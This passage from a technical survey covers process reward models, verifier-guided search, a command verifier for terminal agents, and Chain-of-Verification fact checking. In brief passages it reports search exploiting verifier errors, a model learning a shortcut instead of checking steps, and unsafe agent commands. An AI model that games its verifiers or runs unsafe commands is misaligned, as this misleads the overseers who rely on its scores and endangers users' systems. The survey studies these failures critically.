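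Their own method, TIPS, uses this written reasoning to train without step labels. The model reads a solution, writes an analysis, labels each step and finally predicts whether the whole solution is right. Training rewards the model only if that final prediction is correct. The reward makes the entire response more likely, including the analysis and the step labels, which nobody has checked.

This can work because checking the steps is often the best way to judge the result. One solution in the study wrongly evaluates 0 raised to an enormous power as 1 by applying the rule that any positive integer to the power 0 is 1. A model that detects the swapped base and exponent will correctly predict that the answer is wrong. Over many examples, analyses that find real mistakes earn more reward than those that do not.

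TIPS trained a four-billion-parameter reasoning model on just 3,200 solutions, raising its ProcessBench score from 60.3 to 85.2, higher than every other trained process reward model in the comparison. The case for step labels had looked strongest on this benchmark, and this result weakens it. However, the model could already check steps fairly well before this training, which may have mostly drawn out that ability.

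Fan and colleagues also give a theoretical argument. Let Z be the written analysis, Y the true step labels, D whether the solution is right, R what the model has worked out before it starts writing, and Pₑ how often its final prediction is wrong. Then

$$I(Z;Y \mid R) \;\ge\; H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y,R)$$

The left side is the information the analysis contains about the steps. On the right, H(D | R) measures how uncertain the outcome is before the analysis. The formula subtracts one term for errors in the final prediction and another for cases where knowing the step labels would not determine the outcome. So the analysis must contain information about the steps if the outcome is hard to guess beforehand, the model predicts it well, and the step labels determine it.

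The guarantee is weak, though. D has only two possible values, so the right side of the bound is at most one bit, while finding the first mistake among 16 equally likely lines takes four bits. The bound also applies to the analysis, not to the step labels that follow it. The evidence that TIPS can locate mistakes comes from the benchmark scores.

When Fan and colleagues trained the older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this way, its outcome predictions improved quickly, but its ProcessBench score peaked early and then fell. They suspect it learned a shortcut for predicting wrong answers without checking the steps. Gains were smaller for AI agents that use tools, where the four-billion-parameter reasoning model's score for finding the first error rose from 43.7% to 49.1%. An agent can fail by omitting a necessary action, which may leave no wrong step to find.

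Getting better at finding errors also did little to help the model choose between solutions. When it chose among eight, it averaged 72.8% before TIPS and 73.3% after, compared with 67.8% for majority voting.

### Blaming the weakest step

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* also trains a PRM from final answers alone, but uses a standard PRM that generates no text. For a solution with T steps, the PRM estimates the probability pₜ that the first t steps contain a mistake, for each t from 1 to T. Training combines these probabilities into one prediction for the whole solution and compares it with whether the final answer was right.

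The obvious way to combine them is to take the highest probability, since one mistake makes the whole chain wrong. In a preliminary experiment, this turned the PRM into an ORM. The last stretch is the entire solution, so the PRM could do all its work there and output a meaningless constant everywhere else. The researchers replaced the maximum with a weighted average that favours high probabilities:

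$$\hat p = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\, p_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_{j} e^{p_j/\alpha}}$$

The setting α controls how strongly the formula favours higher probabilities. For probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, the plain average is 0.37 and the maximum is 0.9. The formula gives 0.52 with α = 1 and 0.87 with α = 0.2. Every stretch keeps some weight, so the PRM has to make sensible predictions for all of them.

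With a seven-billion-parameter model and the Math-Shepherd solutions, this method scored 40.2 on ProcessBench, compared with 27.8 for Monte Carlo labels on the same solutions. The comparison slightly favours the new method, because the researchers chose α using one of the benchmark's four parts. The score is still well below the 56.5 that Zhang and colleagues got from human labels.

Part of the gap may come from treating every solution with a right answer as free of mistakes, when such solutions often contain some. In a separate experiment, the researchers used the human step labels in PRM800K to label whole solutions, counting a solution as sound only if its steps were. With those cleaner labels and a suitable α, the method nearly matched a PRM trained on every step label.

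### Allowing for an uncertain score

Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, accept that PRMs predict future success and try to make the predictions more accurate. They split a PRM's error into two parts. If r is its score for a step, q₁ the success rate of the completer that produced its training labels, and q₂ the success rate of the generator it now has to judge, then

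$$r - q_2 = (r - q_1) + (q_1 - q_2)$$

The first part is ordinary prediction error, but the second remains even with a perfect PRM. If a strong completer succeeds from a step 80% of the time and a weaker generator only 50%, a PRM that predicts the completer's rate exactly will overrate the step for the generator by 30 percentage points.

BayesianPRM has several scoring heads on top of one language model. A small network estimates which heads are most reliable for each solution and weights them accordingly. The system then shifts weight towards the heads that give lower scores, to counter overrating. On four image-reasoning benchmarks, its average best-of-16 accuracy was 56.50%, compared with 54.96% for a standard PRM and 54.32% for majority voting.

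The scores also became better calibrated, with the average gap between predicted and observed success falling from 0.257 to 0.186. The researchers measured observed success by running 16 continuations from each point, so a correct step that the generator cannot continue successfully should still get a low score. The improvement is therefore weak evidence that the PRM recognises correct steps.

### Sorting errors by type

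Most PRMs judge only whether a step is right. Li, Luo and Du (2024), in *FG-PRM*, trained six separate verifiers, one for each type of hallucination:

- contradicting the information in the problem
- contradicting an earlier step
- ignoring an instruction
- calculating wrongly
- contradicting a real-world fact
- inventing something that nobody could verify

Li and colleagues made their training data by having a language model insert errors of each type into correct solutions. The location and type of every inserted error are therefore known without human labelling, but these errors may differ from those that models make on their own. Pandit and colleagues avoided edited solutions in Hard2Verify for this reason. Li and colleagues also tested their verifiers on real solutions with human labels and found a similar pattern. FG-PRM was good at detecting contradictions within a solution, but ChatGPT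 and Claude were better at detecting factual errors and fabrications, probably because they are larger and have more factual knowledge.

When choosing among 64 solutions to each MATH problem, the six verifiers together reached 58%, compared with 53% for a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd data and 48% for majority voting. A single PRM trained on the inserted errors, with only right-or-wrong labels, reached 54%. That suggests the error types help, but the comparison is also between six models and one. A single verifier trained to distinguish all the types did worse than the six.

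In one published example, FG-PRM caught one error in a solution and missed another. The solution gives the correct surface area, 334, for a box with edges of 5, 7 and 11, even though one line uses the wrong edge length. FG-PRM flagged that line as a contradiction and scored it 0.07, while the right-or-wrong PRM scored it 0.80. But FG-PRM gave 0.87 to the line before it, which wrongly calculates 2 × 5 × 7 as 74.

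### Marking words instead of steps

Step-level checking needs text that divides clearly into steps, and it does not show which part of a step is wrong. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) trained small models to score each token (a word or part of a word). Four larger models marked incorrect passages in about 49,000 solutions, and the researchers weighted each model's marks by how well it agreed with stronger models. The resulting detector, TokenHD, scores the text in one pass without writing an analysis.

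On flawed solutions to MATH problems, the eight-billion-parameter version of TokenHD scored 64.6 out of 100 for marking the right tokens, while Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 34.6. But the test suits TokenHD much better than the PRM, because Min and colleagues gave every token in a step the PRM's score for that step. If a 40-token step contains a 10-token error and the PRM correctly flags only that step, it catches every wrong token, but three-quarters of the tokens it flags are correct. It then scores only 40, even though it identified the wrong step perfectly. The reference marks came from two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-5, although human raters gave a sample of them 4.63 out of 5.

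A second experiment better shows how much the extra detail helps. GPT-4o-mini had up to three attempts to fix its own wrong solutions. It corrected 16.9% when told only that the answer was wrong, 19.1% with TokenHD's marks on whole paragraphs, and 19.9% with its marks on exact tokens. Even with the reference marks it corrected only 20.3%, so most of the failures had some cause other than not knowing where the mistake was.

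## Checking each step while the answer is being written

A PRM can also steer an answer while the generator is writing it. In *Let's reward step by step*, Ma and colleagues had the generator replace bad steps before continuing. Their search works like this:

1. The generator proposes a next step, and the PRM labels it positive, neutral or negative.
2. If the label is positive, the search accepts the step at once and moves on.
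3. If not, the generator proposes another step from the same point, up to a fixed number of candidates.
4. If no candidate is positive, the search settles for a neutral one.
5. If all the candidates are negative, the search backtracks to the previous step and tries a different route from there.
6. After a fixed number of rounds, the search stops and the generator writes an answer from wherever it has got to.

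The search takes the first positive step because the PRM was most accurate on positive labels. It was poor at recognising neutral ones. Ma and colleagues also tried two methods that explore many branches, breadth-first search and Monte Carlo tree search, but these did more redundant work without improving the results much.

One of their examples asks how far James runs in a week if he runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The answer is 540 metres, but a published wrong solution forgets that he trains three times and gives 180. With a limit of three candidates per step and a PRM that makes no mistakes, the search might go as follows:

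| Candidate step | Label | What the search does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In each session, James runs 3 × 60 = 180 metres | Positive | Accepts the step |
| So he runs 180 metres a week | Negative | Requests another candidate |
| He has three sessions a week | Neutral | Keeps it in reserve and requests another |
| So he runs 3 × 180 = 540 metres a week | Positive | Accepts the step |

If the last candidate had been wrong too, the search would have chosen the neutral one. With three negative candidates, it would have backtracked from the first line, even though that line is correct.

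A false positive does more damage. If the PRM had accepted "180 metres a week", the search would have moved on without reaching the correct candidate. The PRM might well have accepted the next line, "the answer is 180", too, because it follows logically from the mistake.

### Training the PRM for mathematics and code

Ma and colleagues built their PRM from LLaMA-7B, a small open model. They trained it first on MATH problems with worked solutions and then on PRM800K. The first stage made the model's later labels more accurate.

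For code, software produced the labels. It started with correct programs from MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and treated each line as a step with a positive label. It then altered one operation in a line, for example changing `price + tax` to `price / tax`, and ran the unit tests, which compare the program's output with known results. An altered line got a negative label if the program failed the tests and a neutral label if it still passed.

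Altered operations represent only a few of the kinds of mistakes that models make, but the resulting PRM, built from Code-LLaMA-7B, also caught at least one mistake of a different kind. The task was to count how often one string occurs in another, including overlaps. The faulty program deleted the first occurrence and counted the rest, so it would count "aa" once in "aaaa" instead of three times.

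### Small gains over a single attempt

Ma and colleagues compared the search with a single chain of thought from the same generator. HumanEval is a set of 164 programming problems.

| Generator | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA2-7B | 15.7% → 16.2% | 2.4% → 2.6% | |
| LLaMA2-13B | 31.7% → 32.9% | 2.8% → 4.1% | |
| WizardMath-7B | 54.3% → 57.2% | 9.7% → 11.1% | |
| WizardMath-13B | 63.2% → 65.4% | 10.4% → 13.7% | |
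| Code-LLaMA-Python-7B | | | 36.6% → 41.5% |
| Code-LLaMA-Python-13B | | | 41.5% → 44.5% |

Accuracy rose in every case, but not by much. The gain for LLaMA2-7B on MATH is one problem in 500, and the largest gain on HumanEval is eight problems. Code-LLaMA's developers had reported higher HumanEval baselines for the same two models without any search, 38.4% and 43.3%, which would reduce the gains to 3.1 and 1.2 points.

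The tables contain no majority-voting baseline at equal compute, which is a more serious gap. The search may generate several candidates for a step, and the PRM has to score each one, so the method uses more computation than a single chain of thought. A majority vote over a few complete solutions might have performed as well or better with the same amount of computation.

The researchers warn that a poor PRM could make the search less accurate than no search. Their PRM's precision was below 90%, meaning that more than one in ten of the labels it assigned were wrong. They also advise matching the abilities of the PRM and the generator, because a weak generator may never propose a correct step for the PRM to accept, while a generator much stronger than the PRM has little to gain from its labels. The tiny gains for LLaMA2-7B are consistent with the first reason. The experiments did not test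 the second, since none of the generators was especially strong.

### The filtering test

To check whether the PRM's labels were related to correctness, Ma and colleagues had LLaMA2-13B write ten solutions to each MATH problem and discarded every solution containing a step the PRM had labeled negative. This raised the share of correct solutions from 4.25% to 14.4%. In a similar test on HumanEval, with 100 programs per problem from another model, filtering raised the share of correct programs from 30.13% to 36.66%.

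The labels are therefore informative, but 14.4% is the share of kept solutions that are correct, not the share of problems that the system can solve. To raise accuracy from 4.25% to 14.4%, the filter had to discard at least 70% of all solutions, even if it kept every correct one. Some problems may have had no solutions left, and a few easy problems may have supplied most of the correct solutions. If a filter kept only one solution and it was correct, accuracy would be 100% with only one problem solved.

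The unfiltered figure of 4.25% also raises a question about the main results, because it is higher than the 2.8% for a single chain of thought from the same model and slightly higher than the 4.1% for the search. Different sampling settings could explain this, but in that case the settings affect the results about as much as the search does.

### Following several paths at once

The search by Ma and colleagues follows one path at a time. Beam search keeps several, so one wrong label is less likely to ruin the answer. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested beam search on MATH with a version of Google's PaLM 2. With a budget of 16 and a beam width of 4, the generator writes 16 first steps, the search keeps the four that the PRM scores highest, and the generator writes four continuations of each. This repeats until the solutions are complete or the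 search reaches 40 rounds. The system then adds up the PRM's scores for solutions that share an answer and submits the answer with the highest total.

Snell and colleagues also tested lookahead search, which tries to judge each step by where it leads. The generator continues for up to k more steps, and the PRM scores the end of that continuation. This gives better information but takes more compute. They estimate that searching N paths takes as much compute as generating N × (k + 1) solutions, so 16 paths with three steps of lookahead are equivalent to 64 ordinary solutions.

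Snell and colleagues first trained a PRM on PRM800K, but it was so easy to exploit that even best-of-N found bad solutions with high scores. They suspected that GPT-4's solutions in the dataset differed too much from those of their own generator, PaLM 2, so they switched to Monte Carlo labels from PaLM 2. Ma and colleagues had the same mismatch with their LLaMA models.

Beam search clearly beat best-of-N at small budgets, but its lead shrank as the budget grew towards 256 solutions, and it often fell behind. Lookahead search generally performed worst for the computation it used. The researchers think the search was exploiting errors in the PRM. Some of the solutions it found ended in repetitive lines that added nothing, and others had only one or two steps.

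The effect depended on difficulty, which the researchers measured by how often the generator solved each problem unaided. On the easiest two-fifths of the problems, beam search got worse with more computation. On the next two-fifths it consistently beat best-of-N, and on the hardest fifth no method made much progress. Choosing the method by difficulty nearly matched best-of-N with as little as a quarter of the computation, for example 16 solutions instead of 64. But that excludes the computation used to estimate difficulty, for which the researchers drew 2,048 solutions per problem.

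### Losing every good path

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, examined why search falls behind. They compared beam search with repeated sampling, in which the generator writes many independent solutions. They measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one finished solution is correct.

On GSM8K, PRM-guided search led by more than 20 points when each method produced one solution. It was behind when each produced 16, and trailed by about five points at 32 solutions. On MATH, it trailed by nearly 30 points at 32 solutions. The comparison favored the search, which generated eight candidate steps for every path it kept.

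However, high coverage leads to accurate answers only if a verifier can pick the correct solution out of the 32. A program can do this for formal proofs, but most questions need another imperfect verifier, and repeated sampling then loses some of its advantage.

The researchers traced most failures to the verifier. In 77% to 89% of failed searches, the generator had produced valid partial solutions at some step and the verifier had rejected them all. They counted a partial solution as valid if it would get a hard Monte Carlo label of 1, which some faulty solutions also get. They measured this for searches guided by an outcome-trained model that predicts success, not for the PRM.

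The risk of losing the last good path compounds from step to step, as a generator's own errors do. Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, prove this for PRM-guided search and show that generating more candidates may not help, because more bad ones can get misleadingly high scores, as in best-of-N.

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, estimate how many candidates a verifier can handle. They assume that one candidate is right, that its true quality exceeds the others' by Δ, and that the verifier's scores contain random errors of typical size σ. The best-scoring wrong candidate should overtake the right one when the number of candidates exceeds roughly

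$$\hat n = 1 + e^{\Delta^2/2\sigma^2}$$

The limit is below three if Δ equals σ, about eight if Δ is twice σ, and 91 if Δ is three times σ, so a modest improvement in the verifier allows a much wider search. Dalal and colleagues also treat the limit as the point beyond which search may do worse than a single sample, but that does not follow from the model. If only one of 91 candidates is right, a single random draw is almost always wrong, and a verifier that tends to score the right candidate higher will still do better.

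Their experiment gives stronger evidence about how much the quality of the verifier matters. Three small models answered 5,975 questions from mathematics, science, medicine and logic. The widest search kept four paths and considered up to 16 candidates at each step. With a PRM, this search raised accuracy by 3.4 to 8.9 points. With perplexity, a measure of how predictable the text is to the model that generated it, accuracy stayed flat for one model and fell by 3.9 and 5.4 points for the others, although the uncertainty in those two figures is large. The researchers did not test wider searches, so they never reached a point where the PRM stopped helping.

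Two simple changes reduce the damage from wrong scores. Yu and colleagues chose paths at random, favoring those with higher scores, instead of always keeping the top ones. This raised the chance of keeping a valid path by about two percentage points on GSM8K and up to six on MATH. Joo and Klabjan kept high-scoring paths that differed from one another, because a PRM that overrates one path will probably overrate similar ones. They report an average improvement of 17% to 35% over ordinary PRM-guided search.

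Other comparisons are mixed. Zhang and colleagues had their large PRM pick the best of eight candidates at every step, which worked only slightly better than having an ORM pick one of eight finished solutions. They suggested adding backtracking, which Ma and colleagues had already used. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) found that tree search used more computation than best-of-N without beating it, though on only 23 problems. It also found that the PRM became less reliable as the reasoning got longer. Joo and Klabjan assume the opposite in their proofs, so it is unclear at which steps a PRM is least reliable.

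Step-level search works best with a small generator on problems it can sometimes solve. In *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model using PRM-guided beam search was about as accurate on three mathematics datasets as a 32-billion-parameter model.

### Knowing when to stop

If too much searching can do harm, a system needs some way to tell when it has searched enough. An ordinary PRM gives each step one number, which does not show how far to trust it. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, trained a PRM called BetaPRM to give two: μ, the estimated chance of reaching the right answer from that step, and κ, a measure of how reliable the estimate is. Together they give an uncertainty:

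$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\kappa+1}}$$

With μ at 0.8, a κ of 3 gives an uncertainty of 0.2, while a κ of 63 gives 0.05. BetaPRM learns from Monte Carlo estimates with 16 continuations per step. It learns a range of plausible success rates instead of reproducing each soft label, and training penalises it heavily for being confident and wrong.

The system begins with a small batch of complete solutions and averages the step scores of each, after a deduction for uncertainty. It stops if the highest score, minus a margin for uncertainty, is above every other solution's score plus that solution's margin. For example, if two solutions score 0.80 ± 0.05 and 0.65 ± 0.05, the system stops because 0.75 is above 0.70. If the second solution's margin were 0.20, its score might be as high as 0.85, and the search would continue.

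In that case, the system takes the most promising rival and looks for its first step with a low score, or its most uncertain step if no score is low enough. It keeps everything before that step and has the generator write new continuations from there. BetaPRM therefore evaluates complete attempts and uses the step scores to decide which parts to rewrite, whereas the PRM of Ma and colleagues approves each step before the next one is written.

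On four benchmarks of mathematics questions with images, this method used 17% to 34% fewer tokens than always writing 16 solutions, and accuracy was 0.7 to 2.0 points higher. Stopping early saved tokens and also improved accuracy. Without it, accuracy was never higher than with 16 fresh solutions and was usually slightly lower, perhaps because the extra candidates gave the PRM more chances to choose badly. A version with an ordinary PRM and no uncertainty estimate used even fewer tokens but was less accurate on all four benchmarks.

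BetaPRM's gain came from identifying which scores to trust when choosing between solutions. It was no better overall than a standard PRM at finding wrong steps.

### Checking commands before an agent runs them

Language models increasingly work as agents that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. A search can delete a bad line of reasoning and go back, but a command may overwrite a file or install the wrong software, so the best time to check a command is before it runs.

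*Mid-Harness* (Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) places a verifier between the model and the program that executes its commands. At each turn, the model proposes eight commands. The verifier receives the task, the history and the proposed commands, but not the model's reasoning for them. It chooses one command to run, and the system discards the rest.

The researchers tested this with TMAX-9B, a small model trained for such tasks, on a benchmark called TerminalBench-Lite:

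| Verifier | Tasks completed |
| --- | --- |
| None, one command proposed per turn | 50.00% |
| TMAX-9B, choosing from the full list | 51.02% |
| TMAX-9B, comparing commands in pairs | 54.76% |
| TMAX-9B, trained on GPT-5.6 Sol's comparisons | 57.14% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, choosing from the full list | 68.03% |

GPT-5.6 Sol is a much stronger model from OpenAI. Its result shows that the small model often proposed a useful command but could not recognise it. GPT-5.6 Sol might do better by carrying out the tasks itself, so the result does not show that using it to choose among the small model's commands is sensible. Comparing commands in pairs takes many more tokens, since eight commands form 28 pairs. In each run, the small model wrote about 126,000 tokens of comparisons, compared with 600 when it chose from the full list.

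Training on the stronger model's comparisons did not always help. On the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1, TMAX-9B completed 21.72% of tasks without a verifier, 27.34% when it compared its own commands in pairs, and 26.59% after this training. A far larger model, Nemotron3 Ultra, improved from 50.94% to 56.18% on the same benchmark by comparing its own commands.

Kang and colleagues also examined cases where the trained verifier disagreed with GPT-5.6 Sol and another model judged the verifier clearly wrong. In about two-thirds of them, the verifier had misjudged what a command would do or whether it could run. Both are hard to predict from text alone because they depend on the state of the computer.

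The experiments measured only whether agents finished their tasks, and a command that helps finish a task can still be unsafe. The researchers therefore recommend keeping other safeguards, such as restricted permissions, isolated environments and human approval for sensitive or irreversible actions.

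## Checking the facts in a finished draft with independent questions

Dhuliawala and colleagues at Meta designed Chain-of-Verification (CoVe), a method for checking the facts in a finished draft. A single language model writes a draft, writes questions about it, answers them and revises the draft. The method uses only prompts, with no separate verifier, further training or search engine.

Their main example is a request to name some politicians born in New York City, which ChatGPT got wrong at the time. CoVe deals with it in four stages:

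1. The model writes a draft, a list that begins with Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg.
2. It reads the request and the draft, and writes questions to test the draft's claims, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"
3. It answers the questions: Clinton was born in Chicago, Trump in Queens (part of New York City) and Bloomberg in Boston.
4. It writes a new list that takes these answers into account. The list now begins with Trump and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez.

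The model could recall Clinton's birthplace but did not use it when writing the list. Clinton was a senator for New York and Bloomberg was mayor of New York City, so both names fit the request except for their birthplaces.

### Hiding the draft

A language model predicts each word from all the text in front of it. If that text lists Clinton among people born in New York, the model becomes more likely to give New York as her birthplace. Dhuliawala and colleagues therefore tried four versions of the method, which differ mainly in the text available to the model when it answers a question:

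| Version | Text available when answering | How the model finds contradictions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Joint | The draft, the questions and earlier answers | While writing the final answer |
| Two-step | The questions and earlier answers | While writing the final answer |
| Factored | One question | While writing the final answer |
| Factor and revise | One question | In a separate prompt for each question, which compares the answer with the draft |

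The model has to read the draft to write the questions, so a question can still repeat an error from it. For example, if the draft says that Hillary Clinton was born in New York, the model might ask "Was Hillary Clinton born in New York?" instead of the more neutral "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"

### Four tests and a score for biographies

The researchers tested CoVe mainly with Llama 65B, an open model from 2023. In two of the four tests, the model had to produce lists. One test had 56 requests built from the Wikidata database, such as politicians born in Boston, and the other had 55 harder ones based on Wikipedia categories, such as Mexican animated horror films. The score for both was precision, the share of listed items that are correct.

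The third test, MultiSpanQA, had 418 factual questions with more than one answer, such as who invented the first printing press and in what year. Its score, F1, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, where recall is the share of the correct answers that the model gave.

For the last test, the model wrote biographies, which are harder to mark because one sentence can mix true and false claims. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, proposed splitting such a text into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information, and checking each against a trusted source, in this case Wikipedia. The score of a text y is

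$$f(y) = \frac{\text{number of facts in } y \text{ that Wikipedia supports}}{\text{number of facts in } y}$$

"Ada Lovelace was an English mathematician born in 1816" contains three claims: that she was English, a mathematician and born in 1816. She was born in 1815, so the sentence scores two-thirds. A model's FActScore is its average score across biographies, excluding any it declines to write.

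An unsupported fact may still be true, since Wikipedia may not mention it. Min and colleagues examined 30 facts that human raters had marked unsupported and found three rating mistakes and one error in Wikipedia. Human rating also cost about $4 per biography, so Dhuliawala and colleagues used an automatic version, in which a language model checks the facts against retrieved passages.

| Test | No check | Joint | Two-step | Factored | Factor and revise |
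| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wikidata lists, precision | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.32 | |
| Wikipedia category lists, precision | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.22 | |
| MultiSpanQA, F1 | 0.39 | 0.46 | | 0.48 | |
| Biographies, FActScore | 55.9 | 60.8 | | 63.7 | 71.4 |

### Why separate questions help

On the Wikidata lists, about 17% of the names in the drafts were right, while the model answered about 70% of the questions about individual names correctly. Naming a politician born in Boston is harder than recalling where a given politician was born, so the higher figure doesn't mean the model became more accurate at the same task.

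Still, 70% is enough for a useful filter. Suppose the model drops a name whenever its answer gives a different city, and is equally accurate about right and wrong names. It then keeps 70% of the right names. It keeps at most 30% of the wrong ones, because a wrong name survives only if the model's answer is also wrong and happens to give the requested city. Precision would rise from 0.17 to at least

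$$\frac{0.17 \times 0.7}{0.17 \times 0.7 + 0.83 \times 0.3} \approx 0.32$$

The factored version reached 0.32 and the two-step version 0.36, so the accuracy of the single answers could explain nearly all of the gain.

The evidence on question wording is weaker. On the category lists, the factored version reached a precision of 0.22 with open questions and 0.19 with yes/no questions. The final lists contained little more than 100 items in total, so the difference is only three or four items. Dhuliawala and colleagues also show examples in which ChatGPT answers an open question correctly but confirms a false claim in a yes/no question.

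Hiding the draft improved the score on all four tests, and that consistency is more convincing than any one of the gains. But in the biographies it added only 2.9 points, while comparing each answer with the draft in a separate prompt added another 7.7.

A newer experiment also found a small effect. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) had eight open models check their own answers to mathematics, science and commonsense questions. The models flagged 55% of their wrong answers when they could see the full answer, and 59% when they first answered verification questions without seeing the draft. They wrongly flagged the same share of right answers both ways. The second check also added the verification questions, so hiding the draft may account for only part of the four-point gain.

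### What the check removed

CoVe also removed correct facts. Across the 56 Wikidata lists, the drafts contained about 33 right names and 165 wrong ones. The two-step check left about 21 right names (36% fewer) and 38 wrong ones (77% fewer).

For the biographies, multiplying the average number of facts by the FActScore gives a rough count of supported and unsupported facts:

| Version | Facts per biography | Supported | Unsupported |
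| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No check | 16.6 | 9.3 | 7.3 |
| Joint | 12.8 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| Factored | 11.7 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Factor and revise | 12.3 | 8.8 | 3.5 |

Factor and revise removed about half of the unsupported facts and only about 5% of the supported ones. It did better than the factored version on both measures, so the separate comparison seems to help the model decide which facts to keep as well as which to delete.

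In one example from the paper, the revision removed a true fact. Asked for the main cause of the Mexican–American War, the model wrote that the war followed the US annexation of Texas, "which Mexico considered part of its territory" even though Texas had seceded in "the 1835 Texas Revolution". When asked separately when Texas seceded, the model answered 1836, and the revised text left out everything after the annexation. The mistake was minor, as the revolution began in 1835 and Texas declared independence the next year. But the deleted passage included Mexico's claim to Texas, probably the most useful part of the answer.

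On the category lists, the factored version lost few correct items, as the average fell only from 0.55 to 0.52 per list. The number of wrong items it removed is uncertain because the published figures are inconsistent. For example, the paper reports 0.50 correct and 0.52 wrong items per list for the two-step version, which would make precision 0.49 instead of the stated 0.21.

Checking does not always remove correct answers. On MultiSpanQA, the factored version raised recall from 0.38 to 0.46 and precision from 0.40 to 0.50. A likely reason is that the answer to a verification question can replace a mistake. If a draft dates the printing press to 1540, for example, a separate question may produce 1450. When the task is to list politicians born in New York, however, learning that Clinton was born in Chicago does not give the model another name for the list.

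### How precision hides the loss

Deleting items raises precision whenever the deleted items contain a larger share of errors than the draft did. In Llama 65B's Wikidata lists, 83% of the names were wrong, so more than 83% of the deleted names had to be wrong for precision to rise. The condition is much easier to meet when the draft is accurate. On the factual recall benchmark described earlier, about 13% of Claude Fable 5.2's answers were wrong, so a check that deleted six right answers for every wrong one would still raise precision slightly.

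Dhuliawala and colleagues compared CoVe with SelfCheckGPT, which removes statements that the model does not repeat consistently when it answers the same request several times. At its strictest setting, SelfCheckGPT raised the FActScore of GPT-3's biographies from 45.3 to 76.5, but left only 3.0 facts per biography, about 2.3 of them supported. CoVe scored 68.6 with 9.0 facts per biography, about 6.2 of them supported. FActScore alone would rank SelfCheckGPT first, so the researchers used a less strict setting in their main comparison.

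They also argue that FActScore is comparable between texts of different lengths, because cutting another model's biographies to ten sentences raised their score only from 41.3 to 42.7. However, cutting off the end of a text removes true and false facts alike, while a check removes the doubtful ones and so can raise the score by deleting too much. Min and colleagues warn that FActScore does not measure recall, so a model can score higher by writing fewer facts or declining to answer more often.

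Later measures are designed to account for missing facts. *VeriFact* (2025) measures how many facts from a reference set an answer covers, and *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) reports the number of supported claims alongside precision. FActScore also gives every fact equal weight, so losing a person's profession counts no more than losing the name of their school. *Beyond Precision* (2026) proposes a version of recall that accounts for the importance of each fact.

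### Where the model's own knowledge runs out

Asking a model more questions does not give it new information. When DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, a check like CoVe might have detected the disagreement and removed the date, but it could not have supplied the right one. If a model gives the same wrong date every time, the check will confirm it.

*Verification Mirage* (2026) found a related problem when models checked answers to questions about medical images. Models accepted their own answers more readily than those of other models, and on average this preference was stronger when the answers were wrong. Hiding the draft prevents a model from copying it when answering the questions, but doesn't correct the false information the model has learned.

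A search engine can supply facts that the model lacks. PerplexityAI, a chatbot that searches the web, scored higher than CoVe on biographies of very rare subjects, while CoVe scored higher on common ones. Overall, CoVe scored 71.4 without using search, compared with 61.6 for PerplexityAI.

That lead depends on the automatic scoring. Human raters had given PerplexityAI 71.5 on the same benchmark, which would make the two about equal. PerplexityAI also wrote 40.8 facts per biography, compared with 12.3 for CoVe. Even at the lower score, about 25 of those facts were supported, nearly three times as many as for CoVe. But PerplexityAI also made far more unsupported claims.

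Automatic factuality scores also depend on other choices. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, compared five ways of training models to be more factual. Changing the evidence source or the judging model affected the results more than any of the training methods did. The usual metrics also counted true statements that were irrelevant to the request, and excluding these lowered precision by 4 to 15 points for models that gave long answers.

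### Tests on newer models

The closest replication gave disappointing results. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Factuality with Explicit Working Memory*, applied the factor-and-revise version to two sizes of Llama 3.1, using an adapted public implementation. They measured VeriScore, which checks claims against web search results and gives the F1 of precision and a form of recall. If S of an answer's claims are supported, its recall is

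$$R = \min\left(1, \frac{S}{K}\right)$$

K is the number of supported claims needed for full recall, which Chen and colleagues set at the median number of claims for each test. F1 is shown here as a percentage:

| Test | 70B, no check | 70B with CoVe | 8B, no check | 8B with CoVe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LongFact | 64.3 | 63.8 | 63.1 | 44.1 |
| FAVA | 52.0 | 49.5 | 51.0 | 38.7 |
| AlpacaFact | 63.8 | 61.5 | 65.3 | 51.3 |
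| Biographies | 37.1 | 37.7 | 28.9 | 25.1 |

Chen and colleagues found that CoVe often produced shorter answers with high precision but much lower recall. For the larger model, this does not necessarily contradict the original study. Chen and colleagues used an F1 score that required K supported claims for full recall, and K was 43 for biographies. By that measure, Llama 65B's biographies in the original study would have scored about 31 before CoVe and 32 after it, even though their FActScore rose by 15.5 points. This conversion is rough because the two metrics divide a text into claims differently, but it suggests that much of the disagreement comes from the scoring.

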